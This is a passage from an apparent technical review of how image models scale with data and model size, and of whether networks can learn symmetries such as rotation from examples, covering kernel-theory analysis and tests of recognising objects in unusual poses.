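The power law also holds only in the middle of the curve. With fewer than about 25 images per category, the ImageNet networks did little better than guessing. Hestness and colleagues expected the error to level off above zero on very large datasets, for instance because some test labels are wrong.

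### Why a logarithm looks like a power law

Under a logarithmic law, accuracy equals *a* + *b* log *D*, where *D* is the dataset size, so ten times the data always adds the same number of points. Under a power law, ten times the data always removes the same fraction of the remaining error, so it adds fewer points each time.

The two are hard to tell apart over a short range. Measure *D* in multiples of the starting dataset. Then *D*^(−β) equals *e*^(−β ln *D*), and as long as β ln *D* is small this is close to 1 − β ln *D*, which is a logarithmic law. As an illustration, take a network with 30% error at 10 million images and β = 0.1, and draw a logarithmic curve that agrees with the power law at 10 million and at 100 million:

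| Images | Error under the power law | Error under the logarithmic law |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 30 million | 26.9% | 27.1% |
| 100 million | 23.8% | 23.8% |
| 300 million | 21.4% | 20.9% |
| 10 billion | 15.0% | 11.5% |
| 1 trillion | 9.5% | −0.9% |

Over the range that Sun and colleagues tested, the two curves never differ by more than about half a point. The logarithmic law can only be an approximation, because at a trillion images it predicts a negative error, which is impossible. Hestness and colleagues found it curious that Sun and colleagues had chosen that law.

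A curve's close fit to existing results is also weak evidence that it will forecast well. *How much data do you need?* (Mühlenstädt and Frtunikj, 2024) summarises work that compared four curves, including the power law and a logarithmic curve. All four fitted measured accuracy well, but each almost always overestimated or almost always underestimated how much more data a network needed to reach a target.

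Extrapolations can be far off, as ImageNet shows. With an exponent of 0.309, training on 2,300 times as many images should cut the error about elevenfold, but by Singh and colleagues' figures it fell by only about a third. The exponent came from adding more ImageNet images, while the billions of extra images came from elsewhere and had worse labels. The test may also have a minimum error that the formula leaves out.

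### Model size and the two-term law

A larger dataset helps less if the network is too small to use it. *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021) reports that, in both vision and language tasks, error follows a power law in the amount of data when model size is fixed, and a power law in model size when the data are fixed. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, combined the two for language models:

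*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

Here *L* is the loss on new text, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. The second term is the extra loss from the model's finite size, the third is the extra loss from finite data, and their sum is the reducible error. The formula for halving applies to each of these two terms separately, so a model whose reducible error comes mostly from its small size will gain little from more data.

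Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula to more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and got β = 0.285. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, read the results of 240 of those runs off the coloured dots in a published graph, repeated the fit and got β = 0.366. Once they had allowed for rounding, most of the remaining disagreement came from software that had stopped the original fit too early, which the original team confirmed. Halving the data term takes 11 times as much text if β is 0.285, but about 7 times as much if it is 0.366.

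Ignoring the floor *E* also makes the exponent look smaller. With the values Besiroglu and colleagues estimated, the loss of a very large model would fall from about 2.88 at a billion tokens to 2.01 at 100 billion. A plain power law through those two points has an exponent of 0.08 instead of 0.366. The 0.08 is close to the 0.066 that Hestness and colleagues measured for predicting words, using different networks and a formula without a floor. Some of the apparent inefficiency of language models in 2017 may therefore have come from counting loss that no model could have removed.

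The two-term law has a flaw that matters for images too. Because it simply adds the terms for model and data, it implies that a given increase in data lowers the loss by the same amount for a small model as for a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this on two grids of language models with 404 and 134 runs and found that extra data helped larger models more. Their version adds one exponent, *k*:

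*L*(*N*, *D*) = (*A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β)^*k* + *E*

With *k* = 1 this is the original law. When Videau and colleagues predicted the loss for more data than they had used in the fit, the average error was lower with the new law than with the original, falling from 1.98% to 0.88% on one grid and from 1.44% to 0.58% on the other. The original law was already accurate in the middle of the grids, and its errors were mostly for models that were very large or very small for their data.

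### More images at the same training length

Zhai and colleagues found an extreme case of the same interaction in images. They trained vision transformers of several sizes on pools of 30 million, 300 million, 1 billion and 3 billion images, for the same number of steps. The longest runs used about 16 billion samples each, repeating every image in the smallest pool about 550 times and every image in the largest about five times.

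They tested the networks on ImageNet in two ways. In the ten-picture test, they left the pretrained network unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on its output, using ten labelled pictures per category. In the other test, they fine-tuned the whole network on all of ImageNet. The large network below has 303 million parameters and the tiny one has 5.5 million.

| Unique images | Large, ten pictures | Large, fine-tuned | Tiny, ten pictures | Tiny, fine-tuned |
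|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 67.2% | 85.6% | 51.6% | 77.5% |
| 300 million | 78.7% | 88.0% | 51.9% | 77.8% |
| 1 billion | 81.0% | 88.0% | 52.2% | 77.7% |
| 3 billion | 81.5% | 88.5% | 52.1% | 77.6% |

The tiny network did not improve with 100 times as many images, while the large one improved a lot, mostly between 30 million and 300 million images.

The 67.2% score makes the benefit of more images look somewhat larger than it is, because the large network got worse when it trained for too long on the smallest pool. It had reached 72.2% after a tenth as many steps. With 100 times as many unique images, the lowest error fell from 27.8% to 18.5%, again by about a third.

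At the shortest training length, about 82 million samples, the large network scored between 49.6% and 50.6% on the ten-picture test, whichever pool of images it trained on. Larger numbers of unique images start to help once a network is large enough, and trained for long enough, to exhaust a smaller pool.

Zhai and colleagues also replaced JFT-300M with JFT-3B and changed nothing else. ImageNet accuracy improved by about one point for both a small and a large network. The improvement appeared before the networks had finished one epoch of JFT-300M. At that stage, networks trained on either dataset had seen the same number of distinct images, so dataset size cannot explain the difference. JFT-3B probably had better labels or a more useful selection of images, so even this modest gain is not a clean measure of the effect of having ten times as many images.

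### Twelve times the images and the same score

The best-known comparison of this kind uses ViT-H/14, a vision transformer with 633 million parameters. Dosovitskiy and colleagues pretrained it on JFT-300M, which has about 300 million images, and it reached 88.6% accuracy on ImageNet after fine-tuning. Singh and colleagues pretrained the same design on the 3.6 billion hashtagged images of IG-3.6B and got the same accuracy.

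Singh and colleagues estimate that twelve pictures with hashtags are worth one JFT picture. If every image were worth the same, twelve times as many images should halve the part of the error that more data can remove, given an exponent of about 0.3.

A third network in the comparison makes the number of images look even less informative. EfficientNet-L2, a convolutional network, reached 88.4% using JFT-300M's pictures without their original labels. It was trained instead on labels predicted by a network that had learned from ImageNet. Training with 3.6 billion pictures with hashtags, 300 million with labels from Google's algorithm, and 300 million with predicted labels led to results within 0.2 points of each other.

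The number of images is a poor guide to how much data a network needs, unless the labels and training method are the same.

The matching ViT-H/14 scores are also less comparable than they look, because the two groups used different training and fine-tuning recipes. Google had not released its JFT-trained ViT-H/14, so Singh and colleagues could not run it on their other tests. The smaller ViT-L/16 scored slightly higher when trained on the hashtagged images than on JFT, at 88.1% versus 87.8%. Near the top of the ImageNet scale, two networks of rather different quality can also easily get the same score.

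### The ImageNet ceiling

Singh and colleagues wrote in 2022 that accuracy on the common tests appeared saturated, and Zhai and colleagues had said much the same of ImageNet in 2021. When Zhai and colleagues extended their fitted curve to infinite compute, the predicted error stayed above zero.

The size of the measured improvement depends on the test. ViT-G/14, which has nearly two billion parameters and learned from JFT-3B, scored 90.81% on a version of the ImageNet test with revised labels. That was only 0.09 points above the 90.72% scored by the older ViT-H/14, which learned from JFT-300M. With ten labelled pictures per category, ViT-G/14 scored 84.86% on ImageNet, more than five points ahead of the older network.

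Singh and colleagues saw a similar effect with two networks of the same design. One was pretrained on a billion Instagram pictures without labels, and the other on 3.6 billion with hashtags. After fine-tuning on all of ImageNet, the first scored 83.8% and the second 87.9%. After fine-tuning on 1% of it, they scored 57.5% and 79.2%. A better pretrained network needs fewer examples for each new task, but most of that advantage doesn't show in a test that provides more than a million labelled examples.

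An extra point on ImageNet is therefore a very poor measure of how much a model from 2025 or 2026 gained from its data. Tests with few labelled examples, or with categories that are rare on the web, leave more room to measure a difference.

### Rare things

A dataset can grow enormously and still contain few pictures of a particular species of snake. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) studies how a model's zero-shot accuracy on a concept depends on how often the concept appears in the training data. "Zero-shot" means that the model has had no training specific to the task. CLIP, for example, can classify a picture by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a goldfish" and choosing the closest match.

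The group collected 4,029 concepts from 27 sets of test tasks. Most were objects, but some were scenes or activities such as brushing teeth. They searched five training datasets, each with 3 million to 400 million image-text pairs, and counted a pair only if the concept appeared in both the caption and the picture. Software searched the captions for each concept, and an image-tagging model searched the pictures. They compared these counts with the performance of 10 CLIP models and 24 models that generate images from text.

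Accuracy rose linearly as a concept's frequency in the training data rose exponentially. An increase from 100 to 1,000 examples of a concept was therefore associated with about the same improvement as an increase from 100,000 to a million. The pattern appeared in classification, in matching pictures with captions and in the visual quality of generated images.

Two further experiments tested whether something other than frequency was responsible. The first examined whether models do well on common concepts only because their training data contain close matches to the test pictures. The group removed the 50 million images most similar to the test pictures from a dataset of 200 million and tested a model trained on the rest. Accuracy fell substantially, but the straight line remained. In the second experiment, it also remained for models trained on 30 million artificial images and captions with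 a deliberately different mix of concepts.

More than two thirds of the concepts were extremely rare relative to the size of the datasets. Concept frequencies were similar across datasets that different groups had collected and filtered in different ways, with correlations from 0.63 to 0.97. Collecting more of the web in the same way will therefore mostly add pictures of concepts that are already common.

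Udandarao and colleagues built a test, *Let It Wag!*, from 290 of the rarest concepts, such as eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. It has 130,000 pictures with hand-checked labels. The 40 CLIP models they tested were up to 20 points less accurate on it than on ImageNet.

This is good evidence that rare concepts are a large part of the problem, but it does not establish that a model needs exponentially more pictures of any given concept. The study mostly compares different concepts, and does not measure how recognition of a single concept changes as pictures of it are added. Rare things may also be harder to recognise. Telling a wormsnake from other snakes, for example, is a finer distinction than telling a dog from a bus. The artificial dataset partly addresses this objection because it changed which concepts were common, but its concepts were not equally difficult either.

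The straight lines also pass through averages, because the group sorted concepts into bins by frequency, dropped bins with very few concepts and plotted the mean of each bin. The lines therefore show little about how well frequency predicts accuracy on a single concept. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so the line has to bend somewhere, and some of the plots do dip slightly at the most frequent concepts. As with Sun and colleagues' detection scores, a power law could look much the same over this range.

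Larger models also lost less accuracy on the rare concepts. Among the high-capacity CLIP models, each extra point of accuracy on ImageNet went with about 1.6 extra points on *Let It Wag!*, so the gap was closing. If that continues, the number of examples needed per concept will depend on the model as well as the concept, as it did for Zhai and colleagues' tiny and large networks. A model that shares what it has learned between concepts should need fewer pictures of each one, but Perin and Deny's hypothesis about toys and armchairs casts doubt on how far ordinary networks can do this.

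## Can an ordinary network learn a symmetry from examples?

An ordinary network can learn that turning an object does not change what it is, but mostly for objects that appear at many angles in its training data. In experiments on images, little of that learning carried over to other objects. Small transformers trained on three-dimensional shapes have done better.

A network that learned symmetries would need much less data. According to *A Group Theoretic Analysis of the Symmetries Underlying Base Addition* (2025), a learner whose data follow a symmetry needs only enough examples to infer it, and can then apply it to anything with the same structure, even outside the range of its training examples. For example, a network that had learned about rotation from photographs of toys would need only a few photographs of an armchair to recognize it from other angles.

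### The missing pose

Perin and Deny built their test from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. In the main version, they made eight copies of every image, rotated in 45-degree steps from 0 to 315 degrees. They then removed all the upright copies of one digit, say 5. The networks trained on 5s at the other seven angles and on the other nine digits at all eight. A network that had learned from those nine digits that rotation does not matter should recognise an upright 5.

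They trained three kinds of network for 20 epochs each, and repeated the test with each of the ten digits as the incomplete one. The networks were a multilayer perceptron, in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer; a small convolutional network with separate final weights for each position; and a small vision transformer. All three did about as well on new pictures in familiar poses as on their training pictures, but their accuracy was considerably lower on the missing upright pose.

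Training for more than 1,000 epochs did not help. Perin and Deny tried this because some networks show "grokking", in which they fit their training examples early, do no better than guessing on new ones for a long time, and then suddenly improve.

More angles did help. With eight, the nearest remaining 5 leans by 45 degrees, but with 36 it would lean by only 10 and look nearly upright. All three networks improved gradually on the missing upright pose as the number of angles rose, and with enough angles they succeeded. A network can do this by matching the upright 5 to a slightly tilted one, without learning anything general about rotation.

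The test is unfair for 6 and 9, because a training set without upright 6s still contains upside-down 9s, which look almost the same. This cannot explain failures on the other eight digits.

### A very wide network as a fixed kernel

To explain the failure, Perin and Deny used a mathematical result about very wide networks, which have a huge number of units in each layer. The wider the network, the less each parameter has to move during training. In the limit of infinite width, the parameters of the inner layers stay so close to their random starting values that the network reduces to a simpler method, kernel regression.

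A kernel is a function that scores how similar two inputs are. Kernel regression gives each training picture a weight, choosing the weights so that it reproduces all the training labels exactly. To make a prediction for a new picture, it multiplies each training picture's weight by that picture's similarity to the new one, then adds up the results.

In this limit, the network's design fixes the kernel's similarity scores, and training sets only the weights. If the kernel gives an upright 5 and a sideways 5 a low similarity score, training on any number of rotated 3s will not change it.

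This is a serious handicap with images because, as Perin and Deny point out, an upside-down 4 can share more pixels with a 6 than with an upright 4. They use this to answer the objection that neural networks are supposed to prefer simple solutions and rotation is a simple rule. In research on that preference, "simple" usually means smooth, so that small changes in the input produce small changes in the output. Rotation is easy to describe, but it changes a picture's pixels a lot.

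### The error formula

Suppose a dataset contains *N* rotated copies of a 3, labeled +1, and *N* rotated copies of a 5, labeled −1. The 2*N* pictures are arranged in a circle so that the two digits alternate, and a square table, *K*, lists the similarity of every picture to every other. If the similarity of two pictures depends only on how many places apart they are in the circle, each row of *K* is the row above it shifted by one place. Such a table is called circulant, and a single row determines all of it.

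The discrete Fourier transform splits that row into waves around the circle. The slowest wave is constant, and the fastest alternates between +1 and −1 from each picture to the next. Multiplying a wave by *K* scales it by a number, its eigenvalue λ, which gives the wave's strength in the kernel. The labels, +1, −1, +1, −1, are exactly the fastest wave, whose eigenvalue is λ_N.

If one of the 3s is removed, kernel regression in effect predicts its label by picking the value that makes the full list of labels, *y*, most probable, assuming that similar pictures tend to have similar labels. This value minimizes *y*ᵀ*K*⁻¹*y*.

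Let *t* be the list of true labels, and let δ be a list with a 1 at the missing picture and 0 everywhere else. If the prediction falls short of the true label by ε, then *y* = *t* − εδ, and the quantity to minimise is

*t*ᵀ*K*⁻¹*t* − 2ε *t*ᵀ*K*⁻¹δ + ε² δᵀ*K*⁻¹δ

Its smallest value is at ε = *t*ᵀ*K*⁻¹δ / δᵀ*K*⁻¹δ. Because *t* is the fastest wave, the top of this fraction is 1/λ_N. A single spike such as δ contains every wave in equal amounts, so the bottom is the average of 1/λ over all the waves. The result is the formula that Perin and Deny call the spectral error:

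ε = λ_N⁻¹ / ⟨λ⁻¹⟩

The angle brackets mean an average. The true label is 1 and the prediction is 1 − ε, so the network picks the right digit as long as ε is below 1. Perin and Deny also derive a longer version for any finite group of transformations.

### Four pictures, worked by hand

The smallest useful case has two copies of each digit, so *N* is 2 and the circle runs 3, 5, 3, 5. Let *a* be the similarity between neighbouring pictures, which show different digits, and *b* the similarity between the two copies of the same digit. Each picture's similarity to itself is 1, so the first row of the table is (1, *a*, *b*, *a*). The four eigenvalues are 1 + 2*a* + *b* for the constant wave, 1 − *b* for each of the two middle waves, and 1 − 2*a* + *b* for the fastest.

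| *a* (other digit) | *b* (same digit) | Constant wave | Middle waves (two) | Fastest wave | Error ε | Prediction (true label +1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 2.51 | −1.51, wrong |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.05, barely right |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 2.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.43 | 0.57, right |

In the first row, the inverse eigenvalues are 0.45, 1.25, 1.25 and 5. Their average is 1.99, and 5 divided by 1.99 is 2.51. The kernel regression weights give the same result. Fitting the three remaining labels requires a weight of −2.14 on each of the 5s and 3.14 on the remaining 3. The prediction for the missing 3 is 2 × 0.5 × (−2.14) + 0.2 × 3.14 = −1.51, which is 2.51 below its correct label of 1. The method classifies the missing 3 as a 5 because it is more similar to the two 5s than to its turned copy.

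The other two rows show the two ways to succeed. Lowering *a* from 0.5 to 0.1 makes the digits just easy enough to tell apart. Raising *b* from 0.2 to 0.8 makes the copies of one digit resemble each other more, as they would if the angles were closer together. Perin and Deny call these conditions well-separated classes and dense orbits.

The error falls to zero when *b* reaches 1, because the middle eigenvalues vanish and the average of their inverses becomes infinite. A network has *b* = 1 when its design gives all transformed copies of a picture the same representation. A convolutional network with global average pooling does this for shifts, so it generalises perfectly to a missing position.

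Both conditions corresponded to recognisable properties of the digit images. For a perceptron's kernel, with pairs of digits rotated to eight angles, λ_N rose roughly in line with the distance between the two digits' average images. The average inverse eigenvalue was larger for digits whose rotated copies were close together in pixel space. At the extreme, a perfectly round "o" looks the same at every angle, so its orbit is a single point.

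### What this would mean for data

In this theory, seeing one digit in every pose does not help the network with a digit it has seen in only some poses. The first digit's pictures enter the formula only through *a*, as the competing class. The same is true of the ten-digit version, where Perin and Deny compared the digit with missing poses to each of the other nine in turn. Adding a hundred more toys that the network has seen from every side would therefore not help it with the armchair.

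The training set would therefore need closely spaced poses of every object, and the number of poses multiplies with each kind of transformation, as it did for the chair. Perin and Deny call this a combinatorial explosion and think it may partly explain why large vision models do poorly on objects that are both rotated and rescaled.

The first condition makes this less severe. A bus looks so unlike a dog that a few poses of each may be enough, since the prediction only needs the right sign. The network should need the most examples to distinguish things that resemble each other, such as two species of snake.

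Perin and Deny also note that their networks improve smoothly with more angles, which fits the smooth scaling laws of large networks. That is weak support, because almost any cause of data inefficiency would produce a smooth curve.

*Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning* (2024) gives better evidence that invariances matter. It used artificial images with known transformations to compare what helps a pretrained network on a new task. Learning the right invariances had a very strong effect compared with the number of training images, the network's architecture, or how closely the old and new categories were related. A network trained on the wrong transformations lacked the invariances it needed for the new task.

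### How well the theory fits real networks

Perin and Deny cite work showing that the kernel of a finite-width network changes rapidly during the first few epochs and becomes better suited to the task. The assumption of a fixed kernel is therefore false for the networks people use, which all have finite width, and its usefulness depends on how much error it introduces.

The digits also violated the assumption that the similarity table is circulant, because pictures of a 3 and a 5 do not alternate neatly in pixel space. Perin and Deny made the table circulant by replacing every entry with the average along its diagonal. They say that nothing justifies this step in advance and rely on experiments to support it.

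On pairs of digits, the formula closely tracked the exact error of the infinitely wide perceptron. It also agreed broadly with the errors of a finite perceptron trained in the usual way and of the kernel of a perceptron with five hidden layers. With 13 originals of each digit, the most for which computing the kernel was feasible, the formula no longer estimated the size of the error well but still ranked the datasets mostly correctly. With all ten digits, a trained perceptron's accuracy rose with the number of angles much as the theory predicted.

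A convolutional network with global average pooling fitted the theory worst. Its design does not make it invariant to rotation, yet in the infinite-width limit it made remarkably small errors on the missing pose. Perin and Deny cannot fully explain this, but they suspect that rotated copies of a digit share small local features, such as short pieces of stroke, which pooling can match wherever they appear. The exception is important because many image networks use global average pooling.

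*Synergy and Symmetry in Deep Learning* (2022) explains why a plain perceptron misses rotation and why the infinite-width limit can mislead. Xiao and Pennington asked how one could scramble a whole dataset, training and test pictures alike, without affecting what a network learns. A perceptron learns equally well if someone shuffles the pixels of every picture in the same way, so it cannot be using the fact that some pixels are neighbours. It treats rotating a picture as just one of many ways to shuffle the pixels.

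At infinite width, a convolutional network without pooling no longer benefits from using the same filters everywhere. It would learn just as well if the three colour values were scrambled differently at every pixel, whereas a finite network would learn less well. The fixed kernel therefore loses part of what makes convolutional networks useful for pictures, and may make them look worse at learning symmetries than they are. But the finite convolutional network in the digit experiment failed, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

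Perin and Deny tested networks only on handwritten digits, and they acknowledge that deeper networks, other initializations or datasets such as ImageNet might give a different result. Tests of large pretrained models on photographs of rotated objects are more direct evidence on whether they would.

### Poor transfer in ordinary training

The failure to transfer also appears in experiments that do not depend on kernel theory. In *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) used Kuzushiji-49, a collection of handwritten Japanese characters in 49 classes. They rotated each picture by a random angle and made the class sizes very unequal. Of the 7,864 training pictures, 4,828 were in the largest class and 5 were in the smallest. They repeated this with 30 different orderings of the classes, so that the largest class was not always the same character.

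When a test picture was rotated, the networks' predicted probabilities changed little for characters with many training examples, and changed more the fewer examples a character had. The same happened when the brightness of the background or the thickness of the strokes varied. The networks had trained on thousands of examples showing that these changes do not affect a character's identity, but their predictions became stable mainly for the characters in those examples.

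Showing the rare characters more often helped somewhat but did not close the gap, because repeating five pictures adds no new angles. In a further test, every class had the same number of original characters, and the larger classes only had more transformed copies. The pattern remained, so it came mainly from the variety of transformations, not the number of different characters.

This unbalanced setting is closer to practice than a single missing pose, since web datasets are also unbalanced. The results agree with those of Udandarao and colleagues on rare concepts, but they cannot show how much of the difficulty with rare concepts is due to missing poses.

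Networks do transfer some of what they learn to new cases, and more varied training data increases this transfer. *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations* (2020) tested convolutional networks on pairs of object category and viewpoint that were absent from training. When the training set contained more pairs but stayed the same size, the networks did substantially better on new pairs, although they did worse on familiar ones. Using separate networks to recognise category and viewpoint also worked much better on new pairs than using one network for both.

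### Transformers that go beyond the range they saw

The strongest evidence on the other side is from October 2026. In *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers, with about 51,000 parameters, to classify three-dimensional shapes. Each shape was a point cloud, a list of coordinates of points on its surface. They used data augmentation, adding a small number of transformed copies of each training example.

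The important test used transformations larger than any in training. Networks trained on rotations of less than 90 degrees were tested on rotations of 90 to 180 degrees, those trained on shifts of up to 1.5 units on shifts of 1.5 to 3 units, and those trained on enlargements of up to 1.5 times on enlargements of 1.5 to 2 times. The transformers largely kept their accuracy on ModelNet10, a standard dataset of ten kinds of object, with enlargement the easiest and shifting the hardest. They did nearly as well as PointNet, a network for point clouds with parts that can learn to bring a shape into a standard orientation.

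A network that only matched new shapes to similar training examples would have trouble with this, because no training example was turned that far. Santos-Escriche and colleagues therefore looked inside the trained networks for a mechanism and found one for each transformation.

- For rotation, the networks relied on quantities that turning does not change. Attention compares points in pairs, and one natural comparison is the inner product, which multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results. In two dimensions, the points (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have an inner product of 0.6. A quarter turn takes them to (0, 1) and (−0.8, 0.6), and the inner product is still 0.6. In the trained networks, the attention between points stayed nearly the same when the shape turned.
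- For shifts, attention settled on a single landmark point, and the network in effect subtracted it from the others. The distances from a landmark do not change when the whole shape moves. When the researchers removed the connection that makes the subtraction possible, the network could no longer be accurate and invariant at once.
- For size, the networks relied mainly on a standard component, layer normalisation, that rescales the numbers inside the network to a common size.

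The same networks struggled with transformations that change angles, such as shearing a shape or stretching it in one direction. The group tested these on an artificial dataset of spheres, rings, double rings, pairs of spheres and pairs of linked rings. The labels stay correct because a ring still has one hole however much it is stretched. Even with many transformed copies, accuracy stayed lower than for rotation, shifts and changes in size.

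On ModelNet10, the transformers also learned rotation, shifts and size less easily together than separately. Santos-Escriche and colleagues suggest that the same number of copies covers the combination much more thinly, because it has seven degrees of freedom, with three for rotations in space, three for shifts and one for size. Small errors for each transformation may also add up, and all three mechanisms have to share the same parts of the network. This is a milder form of the combinatorial explosion that Perin and Deny expected, in networks that had learned each symmetry on its own.

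### Why the two results differ

The two studies asked different things of their networks.

| | Perin and Deny | Santos-Escriche and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Pictures of digits, 28 by 28 pixels | Coordinates of points on 3D shapes |
| Rotations in training | All eight for nine digits, seven for the tenth | Less than 90 degrees, for every kind of object |
| Test | The missing pose of the tenth digit | 90 to 180 degrees, for every kind of object |
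| Success requires | Applying what some classes taught to another class | Extending a transformation to larger amounts |
| Result | Failure at eight angles | Mostly success |

The form of the input probably accounts for much of the difference. Rotating a shape given as a list of points changes three numbers per point according to one simple rule, and the comparisons that attention makes are well suited to ignoring the rotation. Rotating a digit given as a grid of pixels moves its strokes into other patches and changes what each patch looks like, so the inner product of two patches need not stay the same. Transformers seem to have a built-in bias towards some symmetries of points in space. Santos-Escriche and colleagues think this may help explain why transformers have done well in chemistry and biology without exact built-in symmetry.

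They also gave every class some transformed copies. Going from 90 degrees to 180 is a real extension, but the experiment therefore did not test whether a network could learn about turning from some classes and apply it to others. Their networks were tiny, and they name images as a case that still needs testing.

The two results are compatible. Perin and Deny conclude broadly that conventional networks have no mechanism for learning symmetries that aren't built in. That now looks too strong for transformers working on point coordinates, but their evidence still stands for images, where the huge datasets are.

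### Learning the kernel as well

Since the network fails because its kernel is fixed, an obvious remedy is to let the data change the kernel, which researchers call feature learning. Real networks do this to some degree, and Perin and Deny say they cannot rule out that it lets a network learn a symmetry in some cases.

*How DNNs break the Curse of Dimensionality* (2024) offers theoretical support. It splits a task with a symmetry into two functions. The first maps all versions of an input to the same value, and the second computes the answer from that value. For rotations around a centre, the first function can be the squared distance from the centre, which rotation does not change. If the designer knows the symmetry, the network only has to learn the second function. Otherwise it has to learn both, and a fixed kernel is not enough. The amount of data needed then depends on the harder of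 the two functions, and for many familiar symmetries the first is smooth and so fairly easy to learn.

Perin and Deny reply that this theory uses a different idea of symmetry. The theory covers answers that depend on only a few directions in the input, possibly after warping, whereas rotating a digit moves its whole image far across pixel space. The disagreement is about which definition fits real photographs, and neither theory settles that.

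A kernel method can learn a symmetry in arithmetic from examples. In *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels*, Tomàs, Mallinar and Belkin (2026) trained one on addition modulo 61, which works like a clock with 61 hours. The method fits the examples, finds the input directions that most affect its predictions, adjusts its similarity score to emphasise those directions, and repeats. After training on a random half of the 3,721 possible sums, it got every sum in the other half right.

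The task has symmetries. Swapping the two numbers does not change their sum, and neither does adding 1 to one number and subtracting 1 from the other. Tomàs and colleagues found that the features their method learned corresponded to these symmetries. When they started it with features for only some of the symmetries, it generalised only to the sums those symmetries could reach.

The method also failed when the 61 sums in which a number is added to itself were held out, getting none of them right after training on the other 3,660. Moving one random example from the training set to the test set raised the score to 98% with one type of kernel, while another type needed 200 such moves to reach 91%. Swapping the two numbers leaves these 61 sums unchanged, so holding them out leaves a training set that is itself symmetrical under swapping. The method learned only once moving examples broke that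 symmetry. Holding out just one sum also caused a failure, because every sum is unchanged by exactly one of the task's symmetries.

This is a reason to be cautious about tests with a very regular gap in the data. A method that can learn a symmetry from half the data may still fail when only one example is missing, and Perin and Deny's formula applies to a single missing picture. But arithmetic tables are very different from photographs, and the gradual improvement Perin and Deny saw with more angles does not look like the sudden jump in the arithmetic task.

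### Methods that search for the symmetry

Another approach is to give the learner an explicit way to find symmetries. In *Efficient Learning and Symmetry Discovery under Exact Invariances*, Soleymani, Tahmasebi and colleagues (2026) proved that under certain conditions, finding them this way requires almost no extra data. The learner starts with a finite group of candidate transformations, only some of which are symmetries of the task. Suppose the candidates are the eight ways to turn or flip a square picture, and the task is to tell clockwise spirals from anticlockwise ones. The four turns are symmetries, but a flip reverses the answer.

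Their algorithm draws candidates at random and uses the data to identify which ones belong to the true group. It needs to find only a few of them, because a small set of transformations can generate the rest, just as repeating a quarter turn produces all four rotations. The number of draws stays manageable as long as the true symmetries make up a large enough share of the candidates, and in the spiral example they make up half. For a standard kind of regression, the method provably recovers the symmetry and needs no more examples, up to a constant factor, than the best possible method that knows the symmetry beforehand.

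The proof makes it hard to argue that learning an unknown symmetry must always take huge amounts of data. But it does not describe ordinary deep networks, and it requires the symmetry to be exact and to be on a given list of candidates. Nobody can write such a list for an armchair turning to show its back, because the change in the image is not a rearrangement of pixels.

Practical methods make fewer assumptions and have fewer guarantees. Some researchers read the symmetries out of a network after training it. *LieAugmenter* (2025) argues that this works only if the task forces the network to become roughly invariant, which may not happen when a large network has little data. In Perin and Deny's experiment, for example, the networks did well in training without learning rotation in a general form, so there would have been little to read out. *LieAugmenter*, by three of the researchers behind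 the transformer study, instead learns the augmentations, so nobody has to specify the symmetry in advance.

Zhou and colleagues tried to solve the problem of rare classes directly. They trained an image-generating model to copy the variation across the whole dataset. Training it without class labels encouraged it to learn changes that apply to every class. They then used it to make varied copies of the rare characters. The classifier became more invariant on rare classes, and accuracy averaged over all classes also improved on unbalanced sets of traffic signs and small photographs. The model learned changes in background brightness and stroke thickness, but Zhou and colleagues did not try it on rotation because they knew of no model of that type that had learned it.

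Other methods train a network on pairs of pictures that show the same thing before and after a change. Some train it to turn one picture into the other, and others, such as DINO, train it to represent both in the same way. Perin and Deny report that such methods generalise to some extent, for instance applying rotations in three dimensions to kinds of object that were not in the training set. This is close to what the child does with the toys, but somebody or something has to supply the pairs. In DINO, the designers choose the alterations, so the network can only become invariant to changes they thought of.

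## Do models trained on billions of images recognise objects in unusual poses?

Networks pretrained on hundreds of millions or billions of images recognise objects in unusual poses better than networks trained on ImageNet alone, but most of those compared with people still do clearly worse. The exception is Google's Gemini, which matched people in a 2024 test, though the reasons are unclear.

Earlier networks did far worse. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) placed 3D computer models of 30 vehicles and street objects at random angles and distances. For the typical object, a standard network trained on ImageNet gave the correct name in only about 3% of poses.

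### Upside-down buses and sideways cannons

Abbas and Deny (2022) tested 38 newer networks in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*. They rotated 3D models of 17 objects around one axis at a time, including a fire engine, a park bench and a hammerhead shark, and rendered about 27,500 images against natural and plain grey backgrounds. They chose objects that an ordinary ImageNet network named correctly more than 90% of the time when they were within 10 degrees of upright, so that any failure would come from the pose.

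Every network was less accurate on the unusual poses, with drops of 14.5 to 45.5 percentage points and an average of 29.5. Networks trained on the standard ImageNet subset did worst, those pretrained on ImageNet's full 14 million images did better, and those pretrained on JFT-300M or IG-3.6B did best. CLIP did not fit this pattern despite training on 400 million image-text pairs, but unlike the other networks trained on very large datasets, it was not fine-tuned on ImageNet's categories.

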